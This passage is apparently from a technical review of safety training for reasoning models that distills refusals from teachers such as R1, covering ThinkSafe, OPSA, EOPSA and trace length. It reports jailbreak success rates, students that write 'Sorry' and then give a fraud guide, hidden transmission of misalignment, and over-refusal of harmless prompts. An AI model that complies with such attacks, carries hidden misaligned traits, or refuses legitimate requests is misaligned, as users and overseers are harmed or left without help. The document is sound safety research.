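The unsafe rate rose for all three students in the main run, but Llama's increase was not statistically significant. Over four runs, Llama's average unsafe rate was almost the same as before training, though it gave fewer safe responses (73.4% instead of 77.3%) and more invalid ones. The increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted over five runs each. The unsafe rate also rose for three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, by 0.9 to 8.4 points. LoRA was not the cause, since training all of Gemma's parameters still gave an unsafe rate of 19.8%.

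Some of Qwen's increase may come from better command of the test languages. Before training, 87% of its Swahili responses were invalid, and an unintelligible response can't count as unsafe. After training, fewer were invalid and correspondingly more were unsafe, although the training data contained no Swahili. Llama, by contrast, gave half as many invalid responses in Javanese after training and correspondingly more safe ones, although the training data contained no Javanese either.

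Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose three causes that reinforce each other. The first is what they call boundary answers, which are safe in themselves but discuss a dangerous or sensitive subject in detail. One prompt asks whether Hitler had some good ideas. The teacher condemned Hitler but mentioned motorways and lower unemployment. After training, Gemma answered with a list of Hitler's ideas and why they appealed to people. The second cause is that students amplify the teacher's occasional failures, and the third is that training on a narrow task makes them forget earlier safety training. The researchers consider forgetting the largest factor and cite a drop of 4.6 to 7.8 points in accuracy on grade-school math.

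Only the boundary-answer explanation was tested directly. A Gemma model sorted o1-mini's answers into simple refusals (57.2%), boundary answers (33.1%) and neither (9.7%), and the students were then trained again on only the simple refusals. Llama and Qwen became safer than they were before any of this training. Gemma still became less safe, but by 7.0 points instead of 16.6. Math accuracy was about as low as in the first experiment. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the safety loss in Llama and Qwen, because it should have hurt safety in both experiments.

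The test does not prove that boundary answers caused the damage, because it also removed the "neither" group, which includes any answers in which o1-mini complied with a harmful request, and cut the training set by 43%. A control with the same number of randomly chosen answers would have helped isolate the effect of size. The study also did not measure over-refusal, so the students trained on simple refusals may have scored well partly by refusing almost everything.

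The study shows that a low unsafe rate in the teacher is not enough when nobody instructs the teacher or checks its answers. It used only one teacher, so it can't show that o1-mini is a worse teacher than R1. Gemma also had little to gain, since its own unsafe rate was already within two points of o1-mini's.

### Answers written by the student itself

If a student model keeps much of its existing behavior whichever teacher it learns from, building on that behavior might be better. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) do this in *THINKSAFE* by dropping the outside teacher. They hypothesize that a model that complies with a harmful request can often still recognize that the request is harmful.

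ThinkSafe takes its requests from SafeChain and has a frozen copy of the student answer them. In a step called refusal steering, the researchers insert a short instruction before each harmful request, saying that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. The copy answers harmless requests without this instruction. Llama-Guard then removes unsafe responses, and the student trains on the rest with LoRA for three epochs, without seeing the instruction. The SFT stage of deliberative alignment works much the same way, but uses a written policy instead of the one-line instruction.

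The models followed the instruction well. Llama-Guard rejected 0.2% of the steered responses to harmful requests from Qwen3-8B, 2.9% from DeepSeek's 7B model and 12.9% from its 1.5B model. After training, Qwen3-8B's average rate of harmful responses on three benchmarks fell from 26.0% to 5.6%, and its reasoning accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. DeepSeek's 7B model kept its reasoning accuracy (69.6% against 69.2%), but it still gave harmful responses to 39.2% of the requests, down from 57.9%. Neither model refused more than 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

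Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a student with some safety knowledge from earlier training. This could explain the weaker result for DeepSeek's 7B model, whose mathematics base model may never have had much safety training. However, the 7B model refused almost every harmful request when told to. It seems to have trouble carrying that behavior over to requests without the instruction. When the researchers re-ran other recipes, STAR-1 made DeepSeek's 8B model safer than ThinkSafe did but left it weaker at reasoning.

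### Why self-written answers should disturb the student less

Lee and colleagues support the method with a mathematical argument about how far the training data lies from what the student would write anyway. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let $w$ be a whole response, meaning trace and answer together, and let $\pi_0$ be the student before safety training. For any other source of responses $q$, the divergence is

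$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_{w} q(w\mid x)\,\log\frac{q(w\mid x)}{\pi_0(w\mid x)}$$

It is zero when $q$ and the student write the same responses equally often, and it grows when $q$ often writes responses that the student rarely writes.

Now suppose a filter accepts only some responses. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the probability that the student's own response to request $x$ passes. Keeping the student's accepted responses and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 gives a filtered version of the student:

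$$\pi_0^+(w\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(w\mid x)}{\alpha(x)}\quad\text{for accepted } w$$

For accepted responses, $\pi_0$ equals $\alpha(x)\,\pi_0^+$. Substituting this into the divergence splits it into two parts, for any source $q$ that contains only accepted responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=-\log\alpha(x)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0^+)$$

The term $-\log\alpha(x)$ is the divergence that comes from accepting only safe responses, and it is the same whichever model writes them. The other term is zero only if $q$ is the student's own filtered distribution, so an outside teacher adds divergence unless its accepted responses happen to have exactly that distribution.

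Suppose, for example, that the student answers a harmful request with safe response A 15% of the time, with safe response B 5% of the time, and unsafely otherwise. After the unsafe responses are filtered out, A makes up 75% of the data and B 25%. The unavoidable KL divergence from the student is $-\ln 0.2$, or about 1.61. If an outside teacher's safe responses are 25% A and 75% B, its data adds another 0.55.

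ThinkSafe's instruction changes what the student writes for harmful requests, so the responses don't come from the student's plain filtered distribution. An instruction that made A and B each four times as likely would add nothing, because the ratio between them would stay the same. But if it made the student write A 10% of the time and B 85% of the time, it would add about 0.93, more than the outside teacher does in the example.

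The theorem compares these costs. Let $\lambda$ be the share of harmful requests, $G_b$ and $G_h$ the outside teacher's average extra divergence on harmless and harmful requests, and $H$ the extra divergence caused by steering. The gap between the average divergences of the two datasets is

$$\mathcal{K}_{\text{teacher}}-\mathcal{K}_{\text{ThinkSafe}}=(1-\lambda)\,G_b+\lambda\,G_h-\lambda\,H$$

Self-written data is closer to the student only when this is positive. On harmless requests, ThinkSafe's data is closer because it uses no instruction there and so adds no extra divergence. On harmful requests, either ThinkSafe's data or the teacher's can be closer. Lee and colleagues also prove an upper limit on $H$, based on how unevenly the instruction changes the probabilities of the accepted responses. If the teacher's total extra divergence exceeds this limit, weighted by $\lambda$, ThinkSafe's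 data must be closer.

Their evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. They report perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model (1 means perfectly predictable). For Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's data has a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1. Perplexity depends on how varied the data is as well as how far it diverges from the student, so a set of nearly identical refusals could also score low.

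Even where the condition holds, the theorem concerns only the training data. It does not show that a student trained on closer data will reason better or be safer, and Lee and colleagues say that divergence alone does not determine performance. For harmless requests, they do derive a guarantee that filtering changes the average score of the target responses by at most the share that the filter rejects, which is 0.7% for Qwen3-8B. This guarantee covers only the kind of requests in the training data, not competition mathematics, and fine-tuning on a finite dataset adds further error.

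The safe data closest to the student's own output may also be poor training data. If a student's responses usually waver before refusing, the filtered ones will too. Training on filtered responses from the unsteered student, which are nearer to the theoretical optimum, left Qwen3-8B no safer. However, the filter in that test also discarded many of the difficult requests. ThinkSafe's safety gains therefore seem to depend on its instruction, which moves the data away from that optimum.

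### Letting another model write the same data

Lee and colleagues tested the idea more directly by swapping teachers. They had Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek's 1.5B model each write a dataset with refusal steering, then trained each model on the other's data. Both models got worse at reasoning, with Qwen's accuracy falling by 22.6 points. Reasoning also got worse in both models when the researchers repeated the swap with Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's 7B model.

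Qwen3-1.7B's large drop could partly reflect a weak teacher, because it started at 64.9% on the reasoning tests and its teacher, DeepSeek's 1.5B model, scored 53.8%. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen fell to about 42%, well below its teacher, and DeepSeek's model also got worse after learning from the stronger Qwen. A mismatch between the models' ways of reasoning fits both results.

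The outside teacher improved safety more in one direction of the same exchange. Lee and colleagues' safety score averages three harmful-response rates and the over-refusal rate, so lower is better. For DeepSeek's 1.5B model, the score fell by 14.3 points with Qwen's data and by 8.0 points with the model's own data. The extra safety came with some loss of reasoning ability, so the choice of teacher is a trade-off here.

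Lee and colleagues also tested larger teachers. Qwen3-0.6B learned from Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's 1.5B model learned from the 7B and 8B versions. They report the ratio of reasoning gained to safety gained. For Qwen3-0.6B, the ratio was negative with every teacher, including itself, so reasoning got worse as safety improved. For DeepSeek's model, the ratio was positive with the 8B teacher and higher with data the student wrote itself.

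These ratios are hard to interpret. A teacher that doubled the safety gain without changing the reasoning gain would have half the ratio, although most developers would prefer it. DeepSeek's 8B model is also based on Llama, while the 1.5B student is based on Qwen, so that comparison changes the model family as well as the size. The results are still consistent with Pathmanathan and Huang's conclusion that a larger teacher is not automatically better.

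### Training on the student's current responses

ThinkSafe's data comes from the student as it was before training, so the student never sees corrections to the responses it writes along the way. On-policy self-distillation supplies them. During training, the student writes a response to a request. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same request with an added safety instruction $c$, and at each position in the student's response it gives its own probabilities for the next token. The student is then adjusted toward those probabilities. The basic loss for one response is

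$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid c,x,w_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,w_{<t})\big),\qquad w\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$$

The teacher in this method writes no answers at all. It only indicates, token by token, how it would have continued.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called OPSA. Fu and colleagues found that the instructed copy and the original model disagree most in the first 10 tokens of a response and much less after about 30. Ordinary SFT weights every token equally, so most of its training signal comes from later tokens. They also searched 30 candidate instructions for the one that most often turned an unsafe response into a safe one, and used a separate instruction for harmless requests to discourage needless refusals.

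They compared OPSA with their own reproduction of ThinkSafe and with SafeChain, updating all parameters instead of using LoRA. The table shows averages over three safety benchmarks and five reasoning benchmarks, in percent:

| Student | Harmful: SafeChain | Harmful: ThinkSafe | Harmful: OPSA | Reasoning before | Reasoning: SafeChain | Reasoning: ThinkSafe | Reasoning: OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
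| Qwen3-0.6B | 46.7 | 19.0 | 15.4 | 51.7 | 39.1 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.5 | 13.8 | 3.9 | 71.4 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 84.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 51.1 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 61.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 34.4 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

All five students reasoned better when trained with OPSA than with ThinkSafe, and four were safer. The OPSA students also refused fewer harmless prompts on average, although Qwen3-1.7B's refusal rate on these prompts rose from 4.6% to 11.9%. Three of the five resisted PAIR attacks less well with OPSA than with ThinkSafe.

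The two methods used the same source of requests, number of epochs, batch size and learning rate, but different safety instructions. Only OPSA's came from the search. This difference could matter a great deal, because Fu and colleagues found in their own tests that students ended up safer when the instruction turned more unsafe responses into safe ones. Giving ThinkSafe the same instruction would show how much of the gain comes from training on the student's current responses.

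Lee and colleagues took 37.2 hours to train Qwen3-0.6B with an on-policy method of this kind, compared with about 3 hours to generate the data and train with ThinkSafe. The two methods were nearly equal on safety, but reasoning accuracy was 1.7 points higher with the on-policy method.

The table also weakens the case that self-written answers protect reasoning. ThinkSafe lowered reasoning accuracy for all five students, by 7.4 points for the smallest. SafeChain's answers, which an outside 70B model wrote, preserved reasoning better than ThinkSafe's for two of the five. In Lee and colleagues' LoRA experiments, ThinkSafe barely lowered reasoning accuracy, so part of the protection they observed may have come from their training method.

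Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *EOPSA* that on-policy methods train mostly on the wrong tokens. Once a student has written a long stretch of an unsafe response, the instructed copy often fails to steer the response back to safety. They therefore test three limits on the length of the student's responses and use the longest at which the copy succeeds at least 75% of the time. They also discard tokens where the two copies differ only in style, and train on those that mark a turn toward caution, such as a switch from "make" to "check". With Qwen3-1.7B, this leaves about 7 tokens per response, compared with 654 for the plain on-policy method.

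Their comparison covers several kinds of teacher, with averages in percent:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B: safety rate | Over-refusal | Reasoning | DeepSeek 7B: safety rate | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 0.2 | 62.8 | 45.2 | 1.4 | 66.7 |
| STAR-1 | 88.3 | 22.8 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 29.2 | 66.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 79.5 | 2.6 | 60.3 | 70.4 | 4.2 | 64.8 |
| Plain on-policy | 83.5 | 6.8 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 5.4 | 66.1 |
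| OPSA | 88.7 | 10.6 | 59.9 | 93.4 | 12.6 | 65.7 |
| EOPSA | 91.2 | 6.2 | 61.7 | 96.1 | 14.6 | 66.7 |

The comparison with the plain on-policy method is the most informative because only that method used the same amount of data as EOPSA. On Qwen3-1.7B, limiting the length raised the safety rate from 83.5% to 86.1%, selecting tokens raised it to 89.2%, and doing both raised it to 91.2%. ThinkSafe and OPSA trained on about twenty times as much data as EOPSA, so a lack of data can't explain their lower scores, but the longer training might have reduced their reasoning accuracy somewhat. Liu and colleagues also chose EOPSA's best checkpoint for the final tests, which could have given it a small advantage.

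STAR-1's results complicate the idea that outside teachers damage reasoning. Training on its answers, all written by R1, lowered Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score by 5.5 points but that of DeepSeek's 7B model by only 0.4, a smaller drop than ThinkSafe's self-written answers caused. DeepSeek's model had already learned to reason from R1's output, so R1's style was not new to it. This would fit the mismatch theory, and would suggest that the distance between teacher and student matters more than whether they are the same model. But Lee and colleagues' re-runs of STAR-1 do not show this pattern, so it may be specific to these two students or to the training settings.

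Distribution-grounded refinement, another method from 2026, rewrites the responses in an existing safety dataset to bring them closer to what the student would write. This could keep a strong teacher's judgment about when to refuse while reducing the mismatch in style. Unlike ThinkSafe and the on-policy methods, it requires safe answers to start from. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues include it in their comparisons, so there is no matched evidence on how it ranks against OPSA or EOPSA.

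### Traits that the answers do not visibly contain

A teacher can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on these numbers came to prefer owls too. Numbers from a misaligned teacher made students misaligned in a similar way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models.

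A safety filter would not catch a trait that leaves no visible sign in the text. The risk of passing on such a trait is probably low when R1 teaches a small Qwen or Llama model, because R1 has a different base model from the student. ThinkSafe is closer to the owl experiment, in which the teacher was also a copy of the student's base model with an added instruction. Its data might therefore make the student more likely to refuse in general, beyond what the refusals in the data would teach. ThinkSafe limits this risk by leaving the instruction out for harmless requests. None of the safety experiments described here tests for this effect. A test would require training a student on harmless answers from a teacher that had been told to refuse.

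## The instructions given to the teacher and the length of its reasoning

R1 can respond to the same request with indecisive reasoning or a firm refusal, depending on its generation prompt. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues concluded from its answers that R1 often identifies a risk but lacks a rule for what to do next. A few sentences of instruction can supply that rule, and their wording has a large effect on the student model.

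### Three prompts for the same teacher

Zhang, Loye and colleagues had R1 answer the same 4,000 templated requests with no safety instruction, with the RealSafe instruction, and with their improved version of it. Under the RealSafe instruction, R1 should refuse only if the risks are "very apparent" and otherwise "strictly follow the user demand".

The improved instruction gives R1 less discretion. It covers any request that "violates rules or policies", even if the violation isn't obvious, and requires R1 to ignore later attempts to reframe the request.

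The researchers kept the rest of the pipeline the same and trained four students on each dataset. Each cell gives the average attack success rate followed by the over-refusal rate, in percent:

| Student | Before training | No instruction | RealSafe instruction | Improved instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 63.3 / 0.8 | 38.0 / 2.7 | 14.7 / 5.3 | 6.7 / 6.7 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 60.0 / 2.6 | 36.0 / 1.3 | 10.7 / 5.3 | 6.0 / 5.3 |
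| Qwen3-14B | 60.0 / 2.7 | 58.0 / 2.7 | 13.3 / 6.7 | 6.7 / 10.7 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 52.0 / 2.0 | 31.3 / 0.7 | 7.3 / 4.7 | 3.3 / 7.3 |

Most of the benefit comes from giving the teacher any safety instruction at all. Averaged over the four students, the attack success rate is 40.8% with no instruction, 11.5% with the RealSafe instruction and 5.7% with the improved one. Training on R1's uninstructed answers barely made Qwen3-14B safer, although all of them had passed a safety filter.

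The improved instruction cuts the number of successful attacks from 69 to 34 out of 600. PAIR accounts for 26 of the 35 attacks that no longer succeed. The two instructions perform almost equally on plainly worded questions (3 successful attacks against 2), so the stricter wording mainly helps against disguised requests.

Over-refusal rises from an average of 1.8% with no instruction to 5.5% and then 7.5%. These rates would probably be higher if the training data did not include harmless XSTest prompts. The effect on reasoning is less clear. Zhang, Loye and colleagues describe reasoning as largely unaffected, and the 7B and 32B students score about the same as before training. But with the improved instruction, accuracy fell by 5.3 points for the 8B student and 3.4 points for Qwen3-14B. With the RealSafe instruction, the 8B student lost 0.9 points and Qwen3-14B lost none. One of the three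 reasoning tests has only 30 problems, so chance may explain some of these differences.

The experiment does not show which part of the improved instruction matters, because it differs from the RealSafe instruction in several ways at once. One clause of the improved instruction rules out requests "framed as a fictional or hypothetical situation", which describes many jailbreak prompts. The instructions also shorten the responses: the average in the final training sets falls from 566 tokens with no instruction to 435 and 397 with the two instructions.

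### Five risky patterns in the teacher's reasoning

Zhang, Loye and colleagues studied R1's uninstructed responses, identified five risky patterns in them, and then wrote the improved instruction. To illustrate these patterns, suppose a user asks a model to play a pirate who explains how to break into a neighbor's shed.

| Pattern | What happens | In the pirate example |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of safety awareness | The trace never recognizes the request as harmful | R1 thinks only about the pirate's accent and the order of the steps |
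| Strong vacillation | The trace weighs whether to provide the harmful content | R1 notes that burglary is illegal, then wonders if a story makes it acceptable |
| Weak vacillation | The trace rejects the harmful content but considers keeping the harmless framing | R1 decides not to explain the break-in, then plans how a pirate would refuse |
| Harmful additions | The trace gives useful details while discussing the danger | R1 warns against burglary but names a tool that opens the lock |
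| Inconsistency | The answer contradicts the trace | R1 decides to refuse, then explains the break-in anyway |

The researchers group the three middle patterns together as "overthinking". The RealSafe instruction addresses only the lack of awareness. The improved instruction also forbids considering other ways to fulfill the request, to counter overthinking, and requires the opening "Sorry", to counter inconsistency.

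The safety filter fails to remove weak vacillation, which looks the least dangerous of the patterns because R1 does refuse the harmful part. To test its effect, the researchers used OpenAI's o3 to label the patterns, then trained the 7B student on three sets of 250 filtered responses. Removing every pattern except weak vacillation did not improve on the 45.0% attack success rate of the ordinary filtered set. Removing weak vacillation as well lowered the rate to 21.0%.

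Their explanation is that such examples teach the student to comply partially. A student that has learned to stay in character while leaving out the harmful part may stay in character under a new attack but fail to leave that part out. This is plausible, but the experiment removed whole examples, not just the hesitation in the traces. Many of these examples probably also had answers written in character, and they may have come disproportionately from role-play templates. The drop could therefore come from firmer answers or a different mix of requests in the remaining examples. A cleaner test would keep the requests and answers and rewrite only the traces.

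The improved instruction does not completely remove the pattern either. In one of its training examples, a user asks for a poison recipe and wants the response to begin with an evil laugh. R1 firmly decides to refuse but plans to start with the laugh. Under the researchers' definition, following a user's format while refusing counts as weak vacillation.

Inconsistency also persists in the student. In one failure under PAIR, a student trained with the improved instruction reasons that it should refuse, writes "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" and then gives a step-by-step guide to fraud. In another trace, from a successful defense, the student reasons that its refusal should start with "Sorry" as instructed, although it never received that instruction. The required opening is evidently easy to learn, but it does not guarantee that the rest of the answer is a refusal.

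### Written policies or a plain instruction

The RealSafe and improved instructions each fit in a paragraph and contain little about particular kinds of harm. STAR-1's category policies, which Wang and colleagues based on the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, call for more than refusals. The harassment policy allows academic discussion of hate speech and suggests a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. The self-harm policy requires a compassionate response and a suggestion to contact a helpline.

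A plain instruction to refuse can't teach these distinctions. A student model that replies only "sorry" to a suicidal user would pass most of the safety tests used in this field, so the tests don't measure whether policies produce better answers.

The extra options also give the teacher more room to argue its way around the policies. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues rejected policies for this reason but do not report how often R1 did this. STAR-1 paired each request with the policy for a category that GPT-4o had already chosen, which may have made such evasion harder.

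The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. They prepared three sets of answers to the same 500 harmful requests. For the first set, the model reasoned from detailed rules for the relevant category. For the second, it had only a simple principle, such as respecting social norms and the law, together with example cases. The third set used one fixed refusal without reasoning. The students were Llama-3-8B, an ordinary chat model, and Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model from the company Ruliad. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT, in percent:

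| Student and training data | Plain | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before training | 0.6 | 44.4 | 19.4 |
| Detailed rules | 1.8 | 38.0 | 15.0 |
| Simple principle and cases | 0.3 | 30.5 | 12.2 |
| Fixed refusal | 0.0 | 37.1 | 9.0 |
| Deepthought-8B, before training | 6.2 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Detailed rules | 2.9 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Simple principle and cases | 0.3 | 78.6 | 31.1 |
| Fixed refusal | 0.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |

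The simple principle with cases beat the detailed rules in all six comparisons, though by as little as 1.3 points. Jin and colleagues report that it also preserved more helpfulness on XSTest. They argue that long lists of rules make a model more likely to match requests to rules and miss harms the rules don't cover.

Their result does not show whether STAR-1's policies or the RealSafe instruction works better. The second set has shorter rules and also includes example cases, and either difference could explain its advantage. Neither set uses a plain order to refuse, and R1 wrote none of the answers. A direct test would give R1 the same requests with each kind of prompt and score the refusals for both helpfulness and safety.

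Jin and colleagues also put the rules in the models' prompts without any training, which is closer to how a teacher is used. With the detailed rules, the success rate of PAIR attacks rose from 44.4% to 78.3% against Llama-3-8B but fell from 84.0% to 55.8% against Deepthought-8B. The simple principle with cases had similar effects (72.2% for Llama and 48.4% for Deepthought), so the main problem for Llama was probably the instruction to reason first, not the length of the rules. R1 is a reasoning model like Deepthought, so these results give little reason to expect policies in the prompt to make it less safe overall, though they don't rule out the evasions that Zhang, Zeng and colleagues saw.

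Asking the model to deliberate more can still produce worse training data. Lee and colleagues tried four versions of ThinkSafe's refusal instruction on Qwen3-0.6B. Moving the standard text from before the request to after it made little difference. Asking the model to evaluate the risks and give a reasoned refusal, or to examine the harmful intent and refuse, made the student noticeably less safe. Reasoning accuracy was about the same with all four versions. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop in safety to the extra task. The evidence is thin because it comes from one very small student, but like the results for R1, it suggests that a direct order works better.

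### How short the reasoning can be

If hesitation in long traces does the damage, shorter traces might work just as well. Zhang, Loye and colleagues tested three shorter formats on the same requests, using GPT-4o instead of R1 for the first two:

- For the short format, GPT-4o had to consider the possible harm briefly before answering, and could not refuse without reasoning first. The responses average 155 tokens.
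- For the template format, it went through eight categories of unsafe content, such as privacy and self-harm, and judged whether each applied. The responses average 176 tokens.
- The empty format has no reasoning, only the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request."

The cells again give attack success and over-refusal rates, in percent:

| Student | Improved instruction (R1) | Short (GPT-4o) | Template (GPT-4o) | Empty |
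|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 6.7 / 6.7 | 7.3 / 12.0 | 4.0 / 10.7 | 63.3 / 10.0 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 6.0 / 5.3 | 6.0 / 6.7 | 7.3 / 6.0 | 34.7 / 2.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.7 / 10.7 | 12.7 / 6.0 | 2.7 / 14.7 | 1.3 / 4.0 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 3.3 / 7.3 | 1.3 / 2.7 | 2.7 / 6.0 | 26.7 / 3.3 |

Long reasoning is not necessary for good results on these tests. The students trained on short and template reasoning were about as safe as those trained on R1's longer traces, and their average reasoning accuracy was slightly higher (63.7% and 64.1% against 62.7%). This comparison can't isolate the effect of length, because the teacher changed along with the format. GPT-4o may write firmer refusals than R1, which could offset some disadvantage of short reasoning. Training a student on short traces from R1 would separate the two effects.

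Zhang, Loye and colleagues explain the result by comparing training examples for the poison request. All three formats contain an analysis of the problem, a check against safety rules and a decision on how to respond. The longer trace also contains speculation about whether the user might just be curious or playful, which does not change the decision. The researchers add that a short trace gives an attacker less to exploit.

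This explanation suits the tests, which consist of requests that a model should always refuse. Considering other readings of a request is more useful when the request is ambiguous, and of these tests, only XSTest could show that benefit. Its results are mixed, with the short format leading to more over-refusal than R1's longer traces in two students and less in the other two. In one failure of the template format, the student went through the categories, accepted the user's claim that a question about breaching a company network was educational, and answered it.

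Training the student to produce a single safety sentence can improve its safety. Lee and colleagues tested SafePath, which trains the student only to begin its trace with "Let's think about safety first" when a prompt is harmful. With the same prompts as ThinkSafe, SafePath lowered Qwen3-8B's safety score (lower is better) from 19.6 to 11.5, about half of the improvement from ThinkSafe's full responses, which lowered it to 4.5. The student's reasoning accuracy was almost the same with both methods.

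Training on a fixed thought followed by a flat refusal, a method called DirectRefusal, works much less well. In Lee and colleagues' re-runs, it made Qwen3-0.6B refuse 83.6% of harmless XSTest prompts and DeepSeek's 8B model refuse 50.0%. The thought is the same for every request, so the student can't learn from it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The dataset's lack of harmless examples probably matters at least as much.

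### Removing the traces from reasoning data

The empty format performed worst for the three DeepSeek students, and it had no effect on the 7B model's average attack success rate. This seems to contradict Jiang's group, who made the same model almost perfectly safe on StrongREJECT by forcing it to skip its reasoning. Fine-tuning doesn't force the trace to be empty, so a student can still generate reasoning.

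One can see why this matters by splitting up the probability of a refusal. Let $\varnothing$ be an empty trace and $z$ any other trace:

$$P(\text{refuse}\mid x)=\pi_\theta(\varnothing\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(\text{refuse}\mid x,\varnothing)+\sum_{z\neq\varnothing}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(\text{refuse}\mid x,z)$$

Refusals without traces train only the first term, because they teach the student to skip its reasoning on harmful requests and then refuse, but give it no practice at refusing after it has started to reason. For example, if a student skipped its reasoning on 40% of harmful requests and refused 99% of those, but refused only 35% of the rest, it would refuse 61% overall.

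Zhang, Loye and colleagues describe this behavior. When their student recognizes a harmful request, it leaves the trace empty and refuses. If it misses the harm, it may write an ordinary trace and comply. An ordinary chat model never writes a separate trace, so only the first term applies to it. Training it on bare refusals therefore affects every response.

STAR-1 provides a more direct comparison of the two kinds of student. Wang and colleagues removed the traces from its 1,000 examples and kept R1's answers, so the teacher and the requests stayed the same. They report average safety rates on four benchmarks, in percent:

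| Student | Before training | With traces | Without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 89.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B chat model | 81.6 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| Qwen 7B chat model | 80.7 | 93.8 | 97.5 |
| Llama 8B chat model | 85.0 | 91.4 | 97.7 |

Including the traces made all three reasoning models safer and all three chat models less safe. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning data disrupts chat models' existing safety habits, perhaps by making them forget earlier training. But forgetting may not be needed to explain the result, because Llama-3-8B became much easier to attack when Jin and colleagues prompted it to reason about safety rules, without any training. Chat models learn to refuse at the start of a response, and reasoning at length first may weaken that habit.

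The chat models trained without reasoning traces were safer than those trained with them, mostly on real conversations and disguised requests. The Llama model's safety rate on WildChat was 91.1% without traces and 78.6% with them, while on StrongREJECT it was almost perfect either way. This comparison does not include over-refusal, and STAR-1 contains only harmful requests, so the students trained without traces may simply refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

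Wang and colleagues also note that traces help less as reasoning models get larger. That trend is based on three models, and the two largest are nearly the same size but come from different families, so model family may matter as much as size.

Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on ThinkSafe's data, but removed the traces from the refusals and not from the harmless examples. DeepSeek's 7B model had a safety score (lower is safer) of 29.5 with the traces and 44.4 without them, slightly worse than its 43.7 before any training. Removing the traces raised the 8B model's score from 19.1 to 33.7 and lowered its reasoning accuracy from 67.6% to 64.1%.

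By contrast, Qwen3-0.6B's safety score improved from 29.6 to 27.0 when the researchers removed the traces, though its reasoning accuracy still fell by 2 points. This result conflicts with an appendix to the study, which describes the loss of safety as consistent across the Qwen models. The 2.6-point difference comes from a single run and could be chance. Such a small model may also write poor safety reasoning and learn a bare refusal more easily.

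Whether the harmless examples contain reasoning may explain why removing traces did more damage in some experiments than in others. Zhang, Loye and colleagues and Lee and colleagues kept reasoning in their harmless examples, and bare refusals did not make DeepSeek's 7B model safer in either case. In STAR-1 without traces, no example contained reasoning, and the same model's safety rate rose by 33.8 points. A student trained on both formats has to classify each request as harmful or harmless before it starts reasoning, while one trained only on bare answers can learn to skip reasoning for all requests. No experiment has varied only the presence of reasoning in the harmless examples.

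Mixing the formats can also harm ordinary reasoning. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 57.8% when Lee and colleagues removed the traces from its refusals. They suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking makes the student's reasoning unstable. With Zhang, Loye and colleagues' empty format, Qwen3-14B's score on LiveCodeBench dropped from 63.9% to 25.9%, while its math scores barely changed. The 32B DeepSeek model kept its coding score but fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH-500. These students may have started skipping their reasoning on some harmless problems. The length of their responses on those tests would show whether they did.

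Two results do not fit the rule that reasoning models need traces. Qwen3-14B had its lowest attack success rate, 1.3%, with the empty format. Qwen3 models already have a mode that skips reasoning, so this student may have learned to use it reliably for harmful requests. Deepthought-8B was also far safer after training on fixed refusals than after training on either kind of reasoning. However, Jin and colleagues found that training on fixed refusals also made it refuse many more harmless requests. They also found that some of the case-based reasoning examples ended in compliance with harmful requests, which could easily make them worse than having no traces.

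## Filtering the answers

Even a well-instructed teacher sometimes writes an unsafe or badly reasoned answer, so developers check the answers before training on them. Different checks test for different things. Suppose R1 receives the earlier request to play a pirate who explains how to break into a neighbor's shed. Its reasoning reaches a refusal, then spends a paragraph on how a pirate would phrase it. Its final answer is, "Sorry, matey, I'll not help ye rob a shed."

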